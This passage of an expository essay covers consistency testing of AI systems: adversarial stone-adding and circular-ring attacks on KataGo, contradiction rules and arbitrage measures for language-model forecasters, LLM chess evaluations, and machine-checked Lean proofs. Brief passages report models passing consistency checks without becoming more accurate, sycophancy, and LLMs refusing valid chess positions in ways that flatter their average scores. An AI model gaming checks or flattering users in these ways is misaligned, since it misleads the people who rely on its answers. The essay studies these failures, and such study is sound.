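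$$|V(s)-V(s_b)|\le 0.1$$

Here $s_b$ is the position with the extra stone and the same player to move. The researchers also allowed extra stones only on points that were almost certainly in one side's territory.

The test of a program's moves then goes as follows:

1. Take a position from a game in which the program chooses a good move, according to the examiner.
2. Add one stone, or one of each colour, without changing whose turn it is. Each stone must be meaningless by itself, and together they may change the examiner's estimate by at most 0.1.
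3. Let the program choose a move in the altered position.
4. Count a failure if the new move lowers the chance of winning by at least 0.5, according to the examiner. The original move must still be good in the altered position, and the new move must be bad in the original one.

Suppose the examiner gives Black a 90% chance of winning before the change and 87% after it. If the program then picks a move that leaves Black with 30%, Black's chance has fallen by 57 percentage points, which counts as a failure.

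A second version of the test uses evaluations instead of moves. The program fails if its evaluation is about right in the original position but differs from the examiner's by at least 0.5 in the altered one.

### A group that KataGo stopped attacking

One of the failures comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Black can kill a white group by playing at E1, and KataGo with 50 simulations finds the move. The researchers then added stones at B19 and P1, on the edge of the board, and KataGo switched to E11, which saves four black stones but gives up the chance to kill the white group. Even an amateur can see that E1 is better, because killing the group is worth far more territory.

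In the altered position, KataGo's policy network gave E1 such a low probability that 50 simulations were not enough to find its value. This was partly because of the order of the moves. KataGo's network receives the most recent moves as well as the board, and Lan and colleagues found that it relied too much on the last one. When they reordered the moves so that White played E3 just before the additions, the network found E1 even without search.

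A stricter test could compare the evaluations of a position reached through two different move orders. Every stone is in the same place, so the game value is the same unless a repetition rule applies. The tester wouldn't need to decide whether an extra stone matters.

Lan and colleagues partly fixed the problem by averaging the network's move probabilities over the real order of moves and a changed one. On 19 AlphaGo Zero games, the share in which they could make the network choose a losing move by adding one stone fell from 84% to 58%. With up to two stones, it fell from 100% to 89%.

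### Finding the failures

An average game had about 600,000 altered positions, far too many for the examiner to evaluate with 800 simulations each, so the researchers worked backwards from the end of the game. A stone that makes a difference late usually also makes a difference earlier, when more of the board is undecided, and the search can therefore skip it in all earlier positions.

They saved more time with the triangle inequality. If the program's evaluation $v(s')$ of an altered position is off by at least 0.5, and the examiner's estimates for the two positions differ by at most 0.1, then

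$$|v(s')-V(s)|\ge 0.5-0.1=0.4$$

The examiner has already evaluated the original position $s$, so checking this condition takes only the tested program's evaluation of $s'$. The check eliminated more than 99% of the altered positions, and the search was usually over a hundred times faster than an exhaustive search.

The researchers first tested four programs without search on 99 games played between professionals, between AI programs, or between a professional and an AI program. By adding one stone, they made KataGo's network choose a losing move in 70% of the games, compared with 87% to 93% for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. Adding up to two stones raised the rates to 92% for KataGo and 96% to 97% for the others.

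They then gave KataGo different search budgets on the 19 AlphaGo Zero games. The table shows the share of games in which they found at least one failure:

| Simulations | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, up to two | Wrong evaluation, one stone | Wrong evaluation, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 84% | 89% |
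| 50 | 21% | 68% | 53% | 58% |

The paper's abstract gives 58% as the share of games with a losing move at 50 simulations, but the table gives that figure for wrong evaluations.

The percentages give the share of games in which the search found at least one failure, not the share of altered positions in which KataGo fails. At 50 simulations, the search for wrong moves tried about 90,000 altered positions per game and succeeded in 13 of the 19 games, or roughly once in 130,000 attempts.

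Lan and colleagues consider 50 simulations enough for superhuman play. That is doubtful for the network they tested, because *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold at 64 for a stronger, later KataGo network. Failures also became much rarer when the number of simulations increased from 25 to 50, so these results are weak evidence of how KataGo plays with thousands.

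### When the examiner is wrong

Adding a stone to a Go board can change the position's game value, for example by helping a group escape or providing a ko threat, whereas rotating a chess position without pawns or castling rights cannot. A test that adds a stone is therefore sound only if a person or program correctly judges the stone's effect.

If the stone at P1 had given the white group a way to live, E1 would no longer kill the group and E11 might be the best move. An examiner who overlooked this might count a correct move as a blunder.

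An examiner can also miss real errors. When KataGo examines KataGo, both may misjudge a position in the same way, and the test then finds no disagreement. Lan and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the examiner a hint. They made it evaluate the altered position after the best move from the original position, $a^*$, and used the higher of the two estimates:

$$\max\left\{V(s'),\;1-V(s'_{a^*})\right\}$$

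The hint helps if the examiner has missed a good move, but not if the examiner overrates the position after that move, because the formula then keeps the overestimate.

The researchers therefore asked three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu (a decent club player) to 5 dan (a strong amateur), to check 100 randomly chosen examples. The amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after longer thought and discussion.

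They also compared each new move with the original choice. They recognised all the new moves as losing when the network had played without search, but only 70% when it had used search. If the 13 failures at 50 simulations were typical, an amateur could confirm about nine as blunders and would have to trust the examiner on the other four or so. KataGo still chooses losing moves in some composed endgames after far more than 800 simulations.

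The checker can also be a program. Lan and colleagues repeated the experiment in NoGo, a variant of Go in which capturing is illegal and which has no human experts. The checker was an older kind of search program that had lost all 1,000 test games against the network under test. In 10 of 20 games, the search for mistakes found a blunder that this much weaker program could confirm.

For some positions, an exact solver could replace the examiner. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems on the full-size board for which solvers have proved whether a group lives or dies. These solvers identify a *relevance zone*, the part of the board on which the proof depends. A stone outside the zone cannot change the group's fate, so a tester could add one there without relying on anyone's judgement. However, the proof would not show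 who wins the whole game.

### Games lost to a weak opponent

Wang and colleagues' opponent had to win by normal play, without placing extra stones. It used 600 visits per move and won these shares of its games:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The win rate from 36 wins in 50 games is imprecise, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

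The opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large chain of stones that closes into a ring, with a small group of the opponent's stones inside and more of them outside. The two sides then race to capture each other's groups. A group's *liberties* are the empty points next to it, and the first side to fill all of the other group's liberties captures it.

KataGo could easily win the race by capturing the inner group in time. According to Tseng and colleagues, that group has few liberties and no means of defence. Instead, KataGo plays as though its ring were safe. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

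An amateur can confirm the blunder by counting liberties, and nobody can dispute the result once the stones are captured. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a web page of sample games, lists six games that KataGo, playing without search, lost by 106½ to 137½ points. The exact solver's endgame problems are decided by half a point.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, gives a partial explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Rules of thumb for whether a group can survive work for ordinary groups but fail for ring-shaped ones, which are very rare in KataGo's training games. Ring-shaped groups also confuse people at first, but people usually understand them after a few examples.

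People can also exploit the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

These games also weaken the case for using KataGo as an examiner. With 4,096 visits, about five times as many as the examiner uses, it estimated its chance of winning at 99% in games it was about to lose. An examiner that misjudged a ring in this way could approve the losing move and reject the winning one.

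### A lost game and a wrong decision

The opponent beat KataGo with both colours, so KataGo must have made a mistake in at least some of its defeats, by the same reasoning as for Stockfish's game pairs. A single defeat would not be enough to prove that the loser made a mistake.

If KataGo loses a game after putting its chance of winning at 99%, it made a mistake somewhere. The komi rules out draws, so either the position was won and KataGo made a mistake later, or it was lost and the evaluation was badly wrong. The result alone doesn't show which of the two happened, or at which move.

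Finding the losing move takes further analysis. *Iterated adversarial training* goes through a game in which a version of KataGo with 512 visits lost its ring to another trained opponent. The opponent threatened to split the group at move 217, and KataGo's replies at moves 218 and 220 each used up liberties. The commentary identifies move 222 as the fatal mistake, because the opponent captured everything with the next move. Tseng and colleagues note that a person could defend against this opponent just by not filling the group's own last liberty, for instance by making one of the many available captures instead.

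Lan and colleagues' method identifies the mistake directly by supplying one position, a bad move and a better one. But it does not show that the position would ever occur in a game. Wang and colleagues object that the added stones also create an unrealistic history, in which KataGo seems to have just chosen a pointless move. They add that an attacker who could force KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.

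That objection matters for finding out whether an opponent can beat KataGo, but less for checking whether KataGo evaluates a position correctly, because a person can play sensibly from any legal position, however it arose.

Tseng and colleagues define a standard that covers both cases. A program is *human-robust* if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person doesn't have to predict where the program will fail. KataGo does not meet this standard, because an amateur would defend correctly against the circular attack almost every time.

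### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers began adding circular positions to its training in December 2022. The repaired networks soon beat the original opponent, but researchers then trained new opponents against them. Tseng and colleagues tested the repaired networks and tried two further repairs. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent to attack KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo then used.

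The table shows how often the attackers won at three search budgets for the defending program. A dash means that the paper's summary of results has no figure:

| Defending program | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Circular | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | – | – |
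| KataGo, May 2024 | Circular | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Circular, last attacker in the series | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Circular, two separately trained attackers | 81% and 91% | 4% and 5% | – |
| Transformer program | Circular | – | – | 78% |

The repairs helped. The two separately trained attackers rarely won once the defender had 4,096 visits, whereas the original KataGo lost 97% of its games with that many visits. But the nine rounds of training also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of its games against the unrepaired version when both used 4,096 visits.

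In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, which an amateur would not do. It plays as if it could capture one stone in return, but the superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. One of the opponent's dead groups then comes back to life.

The transformer program played at the level of top humans when it had 32,768 visits. It still failed, so convolutional networks are probably not the only cause, though a much larger transformer might do better.

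Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result by mixing convolutional and transformer designs in one network (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*). On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' collection, the circular attack succeeded 70% of the time against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network also recognised *ladders*, a zigzag chase across the board that beginners learn early, 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

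However, these were existing games, and no new attacker had trained against the mixed network. Such tests can be misleading. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo's own earlier repair, a network trained on circular positions, never lost to the original attacker, but that the attacker won 92% of its games after further training against that network.

Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". Rings can differ in size, liberties and the groups around them, and no training set can include every combination.

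AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights since it switched to KataGo's new transformer networks in August 2026. Nobody seems to have published results for newly trained attackers against these networks. The networks' ratings can't substitute for such tests, because KataGo's training site calculates them only from games between KataGo networks, and two networks with the same weakness may never exploit it.

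## Language models tested for contradictory answers

Testers can check a chess or Go program for consistency by rotating the board, and a language model by comparing its answers to related questions. For example, the probabilities it gives that a candidate will win the next election and that the candidate won't must add up to 100%. Rules like this let testers check forecasts years before anyone knows the outcome.

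Fluri and colleagues, who tested Leela and Stockfish in 2023, also tried the method on language models' forecasts and legal decisions. Their main models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, are long out of date and were probably worse forecasters than people. The models still suited the experiment because nobody could yet grade their answers.

### Four rules for forecasts

- *Negation*: the probabilities of an event and of its opposite add up to 1.
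- *Paraphrase*: rewording a question doesn't change the answer.
- *Monotonic change*: some quantities can move in only one direction. The men's 100-metre record for 2032 can't be slower than the record for 2028.
- *Bayes' rule*: for two events $A$ and $B$, $P(A\mid B)\,P(B)=P(B\mid A)\,P(A)$, since both sides equal the probability that $A$ and $B$ both happen.

One of the test questions was whether women would hold over half of the seats in the US Senate in 2035. Suppose a model answers 10%, and then gives 65% to the opposite question, whether they would hold half or less. The violation is

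$$|0.10+0.65-1|=0.25$$

At least one of the two answers is off by half of that or more. Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2. The last column of the table shows the results of telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and consider both together.

| Rule | Tests | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
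| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Monotonic change | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The high rate for Bayes' rule is partly due to the scale. The researchers took the square root of the difference between the rule's two sides, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches the threshold. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning the presidency and a 50% chance of winning the popular vote. It also gives the party an 80% chance of winning the popular vote if it wins the presidency, and a 90% chance of winning the presidency if it wins the popular vote. The two sides are 0.40 and 0.45, and the square root of the difference is 0.22. Changing one answer by ten percentage points would remove this "strong" violation, whereas a strong violation of negation requires a gap of more than twenty points.

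The monotonic test is more lenient. It measures how far the order of five forecasts, for years from 2025 to 2040, departs from the required order. A model that puts the forecasts for two neighbouring years in the wrong order scores only 0.05, even though those forecasts contradict each other.

Language models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The researchers took the median of several answers to reduce this effect. As a control, they also repeated each question word for word instead of rewording it. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced strong violations in about 6% of these tests, compared with 31% for reworded questions, so random variation explains only a small part of its inconsistency.

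The instruction to consider the opposite reduced GPT-4's violations of negation but not of the other two rules. GPT-4 failed five more times on each of those, which could easily be chance. With the same instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on Bayes' rule but worse on paraphrases. The researchers also asked for a standard rewording of each question before the answer, but this did not clearly reduce violations, even for paraphrases.

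### Bail and human rights

Judges and lawyers often disagree about the right decision in a case, but it is uncontroversial that a worse criminal record should not help a suspect get bail. Fluri and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo follows this rule, using data on 1,560 real suspects. For each suspect, they made five versions with a milder record and five with a worse one, and left details such as age and sex unchanged.

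In 78 cases (5%), the decision moved in the wrong direction. The paper describes these as suspects who had been denied bail and got a better decision with a worse record. But in its detailed results, many of the changes were only to or from "undecided", and just ten were full reversals, three from no to yes and seven from yes to no.

The researchers asked about bail instead of the risk of reoffending because an extra crime can't make a suspect more deserving of bail, but it might conceivably lower the true risk of reoffending in some cases.

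They also tested a smaller language model that they had trained to predict violations of the European Convention on Human Rights. When they reworded one randomly chosen fact in a case, the prediction changed only if the predicted probability of a violation had been close to 50%. They then reworded the fact with the highest attention weight inside the model. This reversed half of the predictions of no violation, but only 7% of the predictions of a violation. As with Leela, guided search found failures that random tests mostly missed, though here it required access to the model's internals.

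### Contradictions measured in money

Violations of different rules in these experiments are hard to compare or add up because each rule has its own scale. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) proposed a common unit, *arbitrage*, which is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

The forecasts serve as prices in an imaginary market. A trader who moves the price of an event from $f$ to $p$ receives $\ln(p/f)$ dollars if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$ if it doesn't, and a negative amount is a loss. For forecasts $f_1,\dots,f_n$, the measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee:

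$$\max_{p}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\omega_i\ln\frac{p_i}{f_i}+(1-\omega_i)\ln\frac{1-p_i}{1-f_i}\right]$$

Here $\omega$ runs through all logically possible outcomes, and $\omega_i$ is 1 if event $i$ happens and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The trader moves the two prices to $p$ and $1-p$. The profit is then

$$\ln\frac{p}{0.5}+\ln\frac{p}{0.4}\quad\text{if the event happens,}$$

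$$\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}+\ln\frac{1-p}{0.6}\quad\text{if it doesn't.}$$

At $p\approx0.449$ the two amounts are equal, and the trader gains about one cent either way. With forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, the sum is also off by 0.1, but the guaranteed profit is nearly six cents. The measure penalises contradictions more heavily when a forecast is close to 0 or 1, since the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than that between 50% and 60%.

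Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules, including several on combinations of events, and counted a failure whenever the trader could gain at least one cent. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks. These rates do not show that o1-mini is less consistent than GPT-4, because the threshold used in 2023 was much looser.

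### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Researchers eventually learn the outcomes of forecasts, so they can check whether forecasters with fewer contradictions were also more accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

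Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters based on eight language models. Across all ten rules, the correlation between the average arbitrage profit and the Brier score was 0.62 for questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 for questions written from news articles. Much of this correlation may only reflect that better models do better at everything. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency correlated more strongly with them, at 0.85 and 0.66.

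The correlation between consistency and accuracy varied widely from rule to rule. For a rule on conditional probabilities, it was 0.92 on the first set of questions and 0.71 on the second. For negation, the simplest rule, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. With so few forecasters and so many correlations, some of the highest and lowest figures are probably due to luck.

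*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found a stronger relation in fifteen newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. Each model saw 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and answered 14 questions about the next day, each in a separate session. The researchers then calculated the profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked.

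In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that the return would fall in a range just below zero, a 38.33% chance that it would fall in a range just above, and an 81.67% chance that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A trader who stakes a third of a dollar on each of the first two events and a third against the combined one gains 1.11 cents whatever the return is.

This profit also gives a minimum for the model's largest error. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the forecasts can be made consistent by changing each one by at most this amount, but not if every change is smaller. The true probabilities are consistent, so at least one forecast in the example is off by 1.11 percentage points or more. The rule for mirrored chess positions, that the larger error is at least half the gap, is the simplest case of this result.

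The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' rankings by consistency and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. This is good evidence that more consistent models tend to be more accurate, at least on this task. However, the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some models' training data may have included the outcomes.

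The relation doesn't hold for single forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly consistent.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, the contradictions almost disappeared. The model could then make its numbers add up without knowing any more about the stock. This may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models on two simple rules. One rule is that Bitcoin must be at least as likely to end the year above \$200,000 as above \$220,000. The paper compared answers about outcomes of the same event, and the models may have considered those outcomes together.

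Adding an irrelevant remark, such as a note that the user felt optimistic or had a gut feeling of around 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B far less consistent. Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a measurable effect.

### Six language models and a rotated chessboard

Language models can evaluate chess positions too, though much less accurately than chess programs. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, Kimi K2 Turbo and Grok 4.1 Fast. Only Gemini reasoned before answering. They collected the answers around the end of November 2025, so the results are about a year old.

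All six models did worst on positions without pawns that the researchers had rotated by 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model, Grok, gave the two positions in a pair evaluations within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, in only 10.6% of the 500 pairs. DeepSeek did so in 1.6%.

The average difference between the two evaluations gives a misleading picture of these failures. It includes only pairs in which the model gave an ordinary score to both positions, and leaves out those in which it refused to answer or claimed a forced mate:

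| Model | Pairs in the average (of 500) | Average difference in pawns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 87 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 32 | 10.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 104 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 366 | 25.3 |

This average leaves out pairs in which a model claimed a forced mate or gave no answer. GPT-5.1 has by far the worst average and Claude the best. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores in 366 pairs, 352 of which were failures that count against it. Claude claimed a forced mate in 274 pairs and left 178 unanswered. A model could improve its average by refusing difficult positions, so Hu and colleagues recommend reporting the outcome of every pair.

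Many of the refusals were wrong. The six models rejected a rotated position as illegal in 1,324 answers, 818 of them on the grounds that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. The models apparently misread the line of letters and numbers describing the board, so much of the failure came before any evaluation of the position. The positions were also unusual because the researchers had removed all the pawns, but the models gave far fewer refusals before the rotation (355) than after it (1,367).

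The other four tests were left-right reflection, exchange of the two sides, a description in words, and a comparison of two positions one move apart. GPT-5.1 was the most consistent on average, with a mean error of 186 centipawns, compared with 194 for Claude. Claude's evaluations were closer to Stockfish's, with a mean difference of 330 centipawns, compared with 362 for GPT-5.1. The other four models ranked in the same order on both measures.

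The two rankings agree partly because the test with positions one move apart compares the change in the model's evaluation with the change in Stockfish's, so it measures accuracy as well as consistency. Without that test, Gemini and Grok would also change places, but only because they are almost tied, and the rankings would still largely agree. However, six models are a small sample, and Stockfish searched only to depth 10.

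### Rules that are less certain than those of chess

A chess position can be paraphrased without changing its meaning. Hu and colleagues described positions in words, listing every piece and its square, the player to move and everything else the usual notation records. Any difference between a model's evaluations of the two versions must therefore come from the wording or from random variation. GPT-5.1's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other in 97.4% of these pairs, and Grok's in 54.2%.

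It is harder to reword a forecasting question without changing its meaning. One of Fluri and colleagues' questions is whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 *deaths* before 2050. A paraphrase uses *casualties* instead, which often includes the wounded. A forecaster could correctly give the paraphrase a higher probability, and the test would count that as an inconsistency. The researchers checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge they may have missed some that differ in meaning.

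Later studies need so many questions that language models write and check them. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 groups of related questions for each of three rules and found no faulty ones. With samples this small, up to 5.8% of the groups for a given rule could still be faulty. This hardly matters if a model fails half of its checks, but if it fails only 1%, faulty questions could account for every failure. A test with this much uncertainty could not measure contradictions as rare as Leela's largest ones.

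Forecasts can also influence the events they describe. If a published forecast gives a bank a 2% chance of failing, customers stay calm, and 2% is about right. If the forecast is 80%, customers rush to withdraw their money, and 80% may be about right too. Two copies of a model could give these two answers without either being wrong. Fluri and colleagues note that their tests don't allow for such cases. Chess doesn't have this problem, because a program's evaluation doesn't change the value of the position.

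### Training a model to pass the checks

Developers can also use consistency rules to correct a model's answers, but the model may pass the checks without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and replaced its answers with the consistent prices the trader would have chosen. This reduced contradictions under the rules they corrected for, but did not reliably reduce them under other rules or make the forecasts more accurate.

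A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would satisfy the rules on negation and paraphrase. It would break the rule that $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$ equals the probability of $A$ and $B$ together, because the product would be 25% and its answer for $A$ and $B$ together would be 50%. Testing more rules therefore makes cheating harder. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts obeys all the laws of probability exactly when no trader can guarantee a profit against it, as *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains. A tester who calculates the largest profit a trader could guarantee has thus checked every such rule for those events at once, although forecasts that pass can still be wrong.

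Removing a contradiction can also make a correct forecast wrong. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest consistent answers are 45% and 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast wrong, which leaves a user who cares only about that question worse off. The sum of the squared errors still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, and moving to the nearest consistent answers can never increase it.

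Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of correcting contradictory forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news before answering. The probabilities it originally gave for a question and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but they missed by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). Replacing them with the nearest consistent probabilities removed every contradiction and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Using another language model without special training to correct the forecasts also removed every contradiction, but made the score 4.0% worse.

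The researchers got the best results by training a small model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on all the related questions before revising each forecast. This reduced the violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% without the reasoning. The result shows that contradictions can point to evidence that a model used for one question and overlooked for another. Because the training rewarded accuracy as well as consistency, the improvement can't be attributed to consistency alone.

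Training a model to forecast can also make its answers more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict events in the news, without rewarding consistency. They report that its arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' long-term questions fell by 44%, although a table in their appendix lists an overall reduction of 15% and an increase in negation violations.

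In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train language models for consistency directly, because ordinary training grades each answer separately. They would also train the models on correct answers, to rule out trivial solutions such as giving every statement a probability of 50%. One of their aims is to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency to change an answer to suit the user's opinion, but they cite experiments in which consistency training made it worse.

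Once developers train a forecaster to follow a set of rules, its following them is weak evidence of anything else. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a second program to invent checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. KataGo's repaired networks support the idea, since they resisted the old attacker but not new ones.

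## Machine-checked proofs as exact tests outside games

Tablebases and exact solvers work because the rules of a game determine every correct answer. Mathematics is one of the few other fields with rules that strict. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic, so it can confirm results whose proofs hardly anyone could follow. Joe Hurd used the proof checker HOL4 on small chess endings. Anthropic and OpenAI used another, Lean, to check two famous results that their AI models found in late 2026.

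### A three-line proof

Lean defines the addition of natural numbers by two rules:

$$a+0=a,\qquad a+(b+1)=(a+b)+1$$

The first rule gives $n+0=n$ at once. It does not give $0+n=n$, which needs a proof:

```
theorem zero_add : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0 => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_add n)
```

The first line is the *formal statement*: adding any natural number $n$ to 0 gives $n$. The other two lines are the proof:

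- For the number 0, `rfl` means that both sides work out to the same thing. They do, by the first rule.
- For the number $n+1$, the proof takes the theorem for $n$ and adds one to both sides, which gives $(0+n)+1=n+1$. By the second rule, the left side equals $0+(n+1)$.

The last line uses the theorem in its own proof. This is allowed because it applies the theorem only to a smaller number, much as a tablebase entry depends only on entries with shorter distances.

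Lean expands these lines into an expression with every step spelled out and passes it to the *kernel*, a small program that checks each step. Only the kernel has to be trusted. It checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician wrote it or a language model found it after a thousand wrong ideas.

An author can still cheat by marking a gap with the word `sorry` or by adding an unproved assumption as an axiom. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so a reader can check for anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

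### Somebody has to supply the answer

Unlike a tablebase, which holds every answer in advance, a proof checker has no stored answers. Somebody has to supply a statement and a proof, and the checker tests only whether the proof establishes the statement.

A rejected proof is weak evidence against the statement. If the last line of the example also read `rfl`, Lean would reject it, although the theorem is true. An accepted proof shows that the statement is true, as long as the kernel has no bug and the axioms don't contradict each other. In consistency tests on chess programs, by contrast, only a failure is conclusive.

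Even a computer can take hours to check a long proof. *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026) reports that its proof takes 11.1 hours to check on one processor core. People need far longer. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and several mathematicians found a serious gap during two months of checking. Wiles published a correct 129-page proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, its model Claude has since written a complete Lean proof in 11 days. That proof is 13 million lines long, but nobody has to read it to know that the theorem is true.

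### The invariant subspace problem

A matrix acting on a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates always has an *eigenvector*, a direction that it only rescales. The line in that direction is an *invariant subspace*, because the matrix maps every vector on the line to a vector on the same line. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar is always true in infinitely many dimensions.

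The main case concerns a *Hilbert space* such as ℓ², the space of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. An operator is *bounded* if it stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor. A subspace is *closed* if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its vectors. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on the Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than {0} and the whole space.

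Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts how hard it was to settle the invariant subspace problem by ordinary means. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer is yes, but a gap was found within days and they withdrew it. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had earlier found a counterexample in a more general kind of space, posted another proof of the same answer. It was only 13 pages long, according to The Conversation's *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?*, but mathematicians still had not accepted it more than three years later.

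The answer is no. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper that constructs an operator on ℓ² with no such subspace. An internal Claude model found the construction. The operator is the limit of operators built from ever larger finite-dimensional ones, and assuming that it has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction.

Anthropic also published a Lean proof, which has 3,640 lines according to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026). In ordinary notation, its main theorem is that there is a bounded linear operator $T$ on $H=\ell^2$ such that, for every closed subspace $M$,

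$$T(M)\subseteq M \;\Rightarrow\; M=\{0\}\ \text{ or }\ M=H$$

A second theorem extends this to every separable infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space.

A bug in Lean's kernel could in principle make it accept a proof of a false theorem. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), published by Go Check Yourself, a small website that reruns computer proofs, describes a test that guards against such bugs. The site rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean, and all three accepted it. A kernel bug could therefore have hidden an error only if all three kernels had bugs that made them accept the same invalid proof.

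Enflo's conclusion contradicts the new theorem, so at least one of them had to be wrong. A consistency test could not have shown which, but the Lean proof shows that the error is Enflo's. It does not show where Enflo's argument fails, and CafeF notes that Claude's paper doesn't either.

### The cost of multiplying matrices

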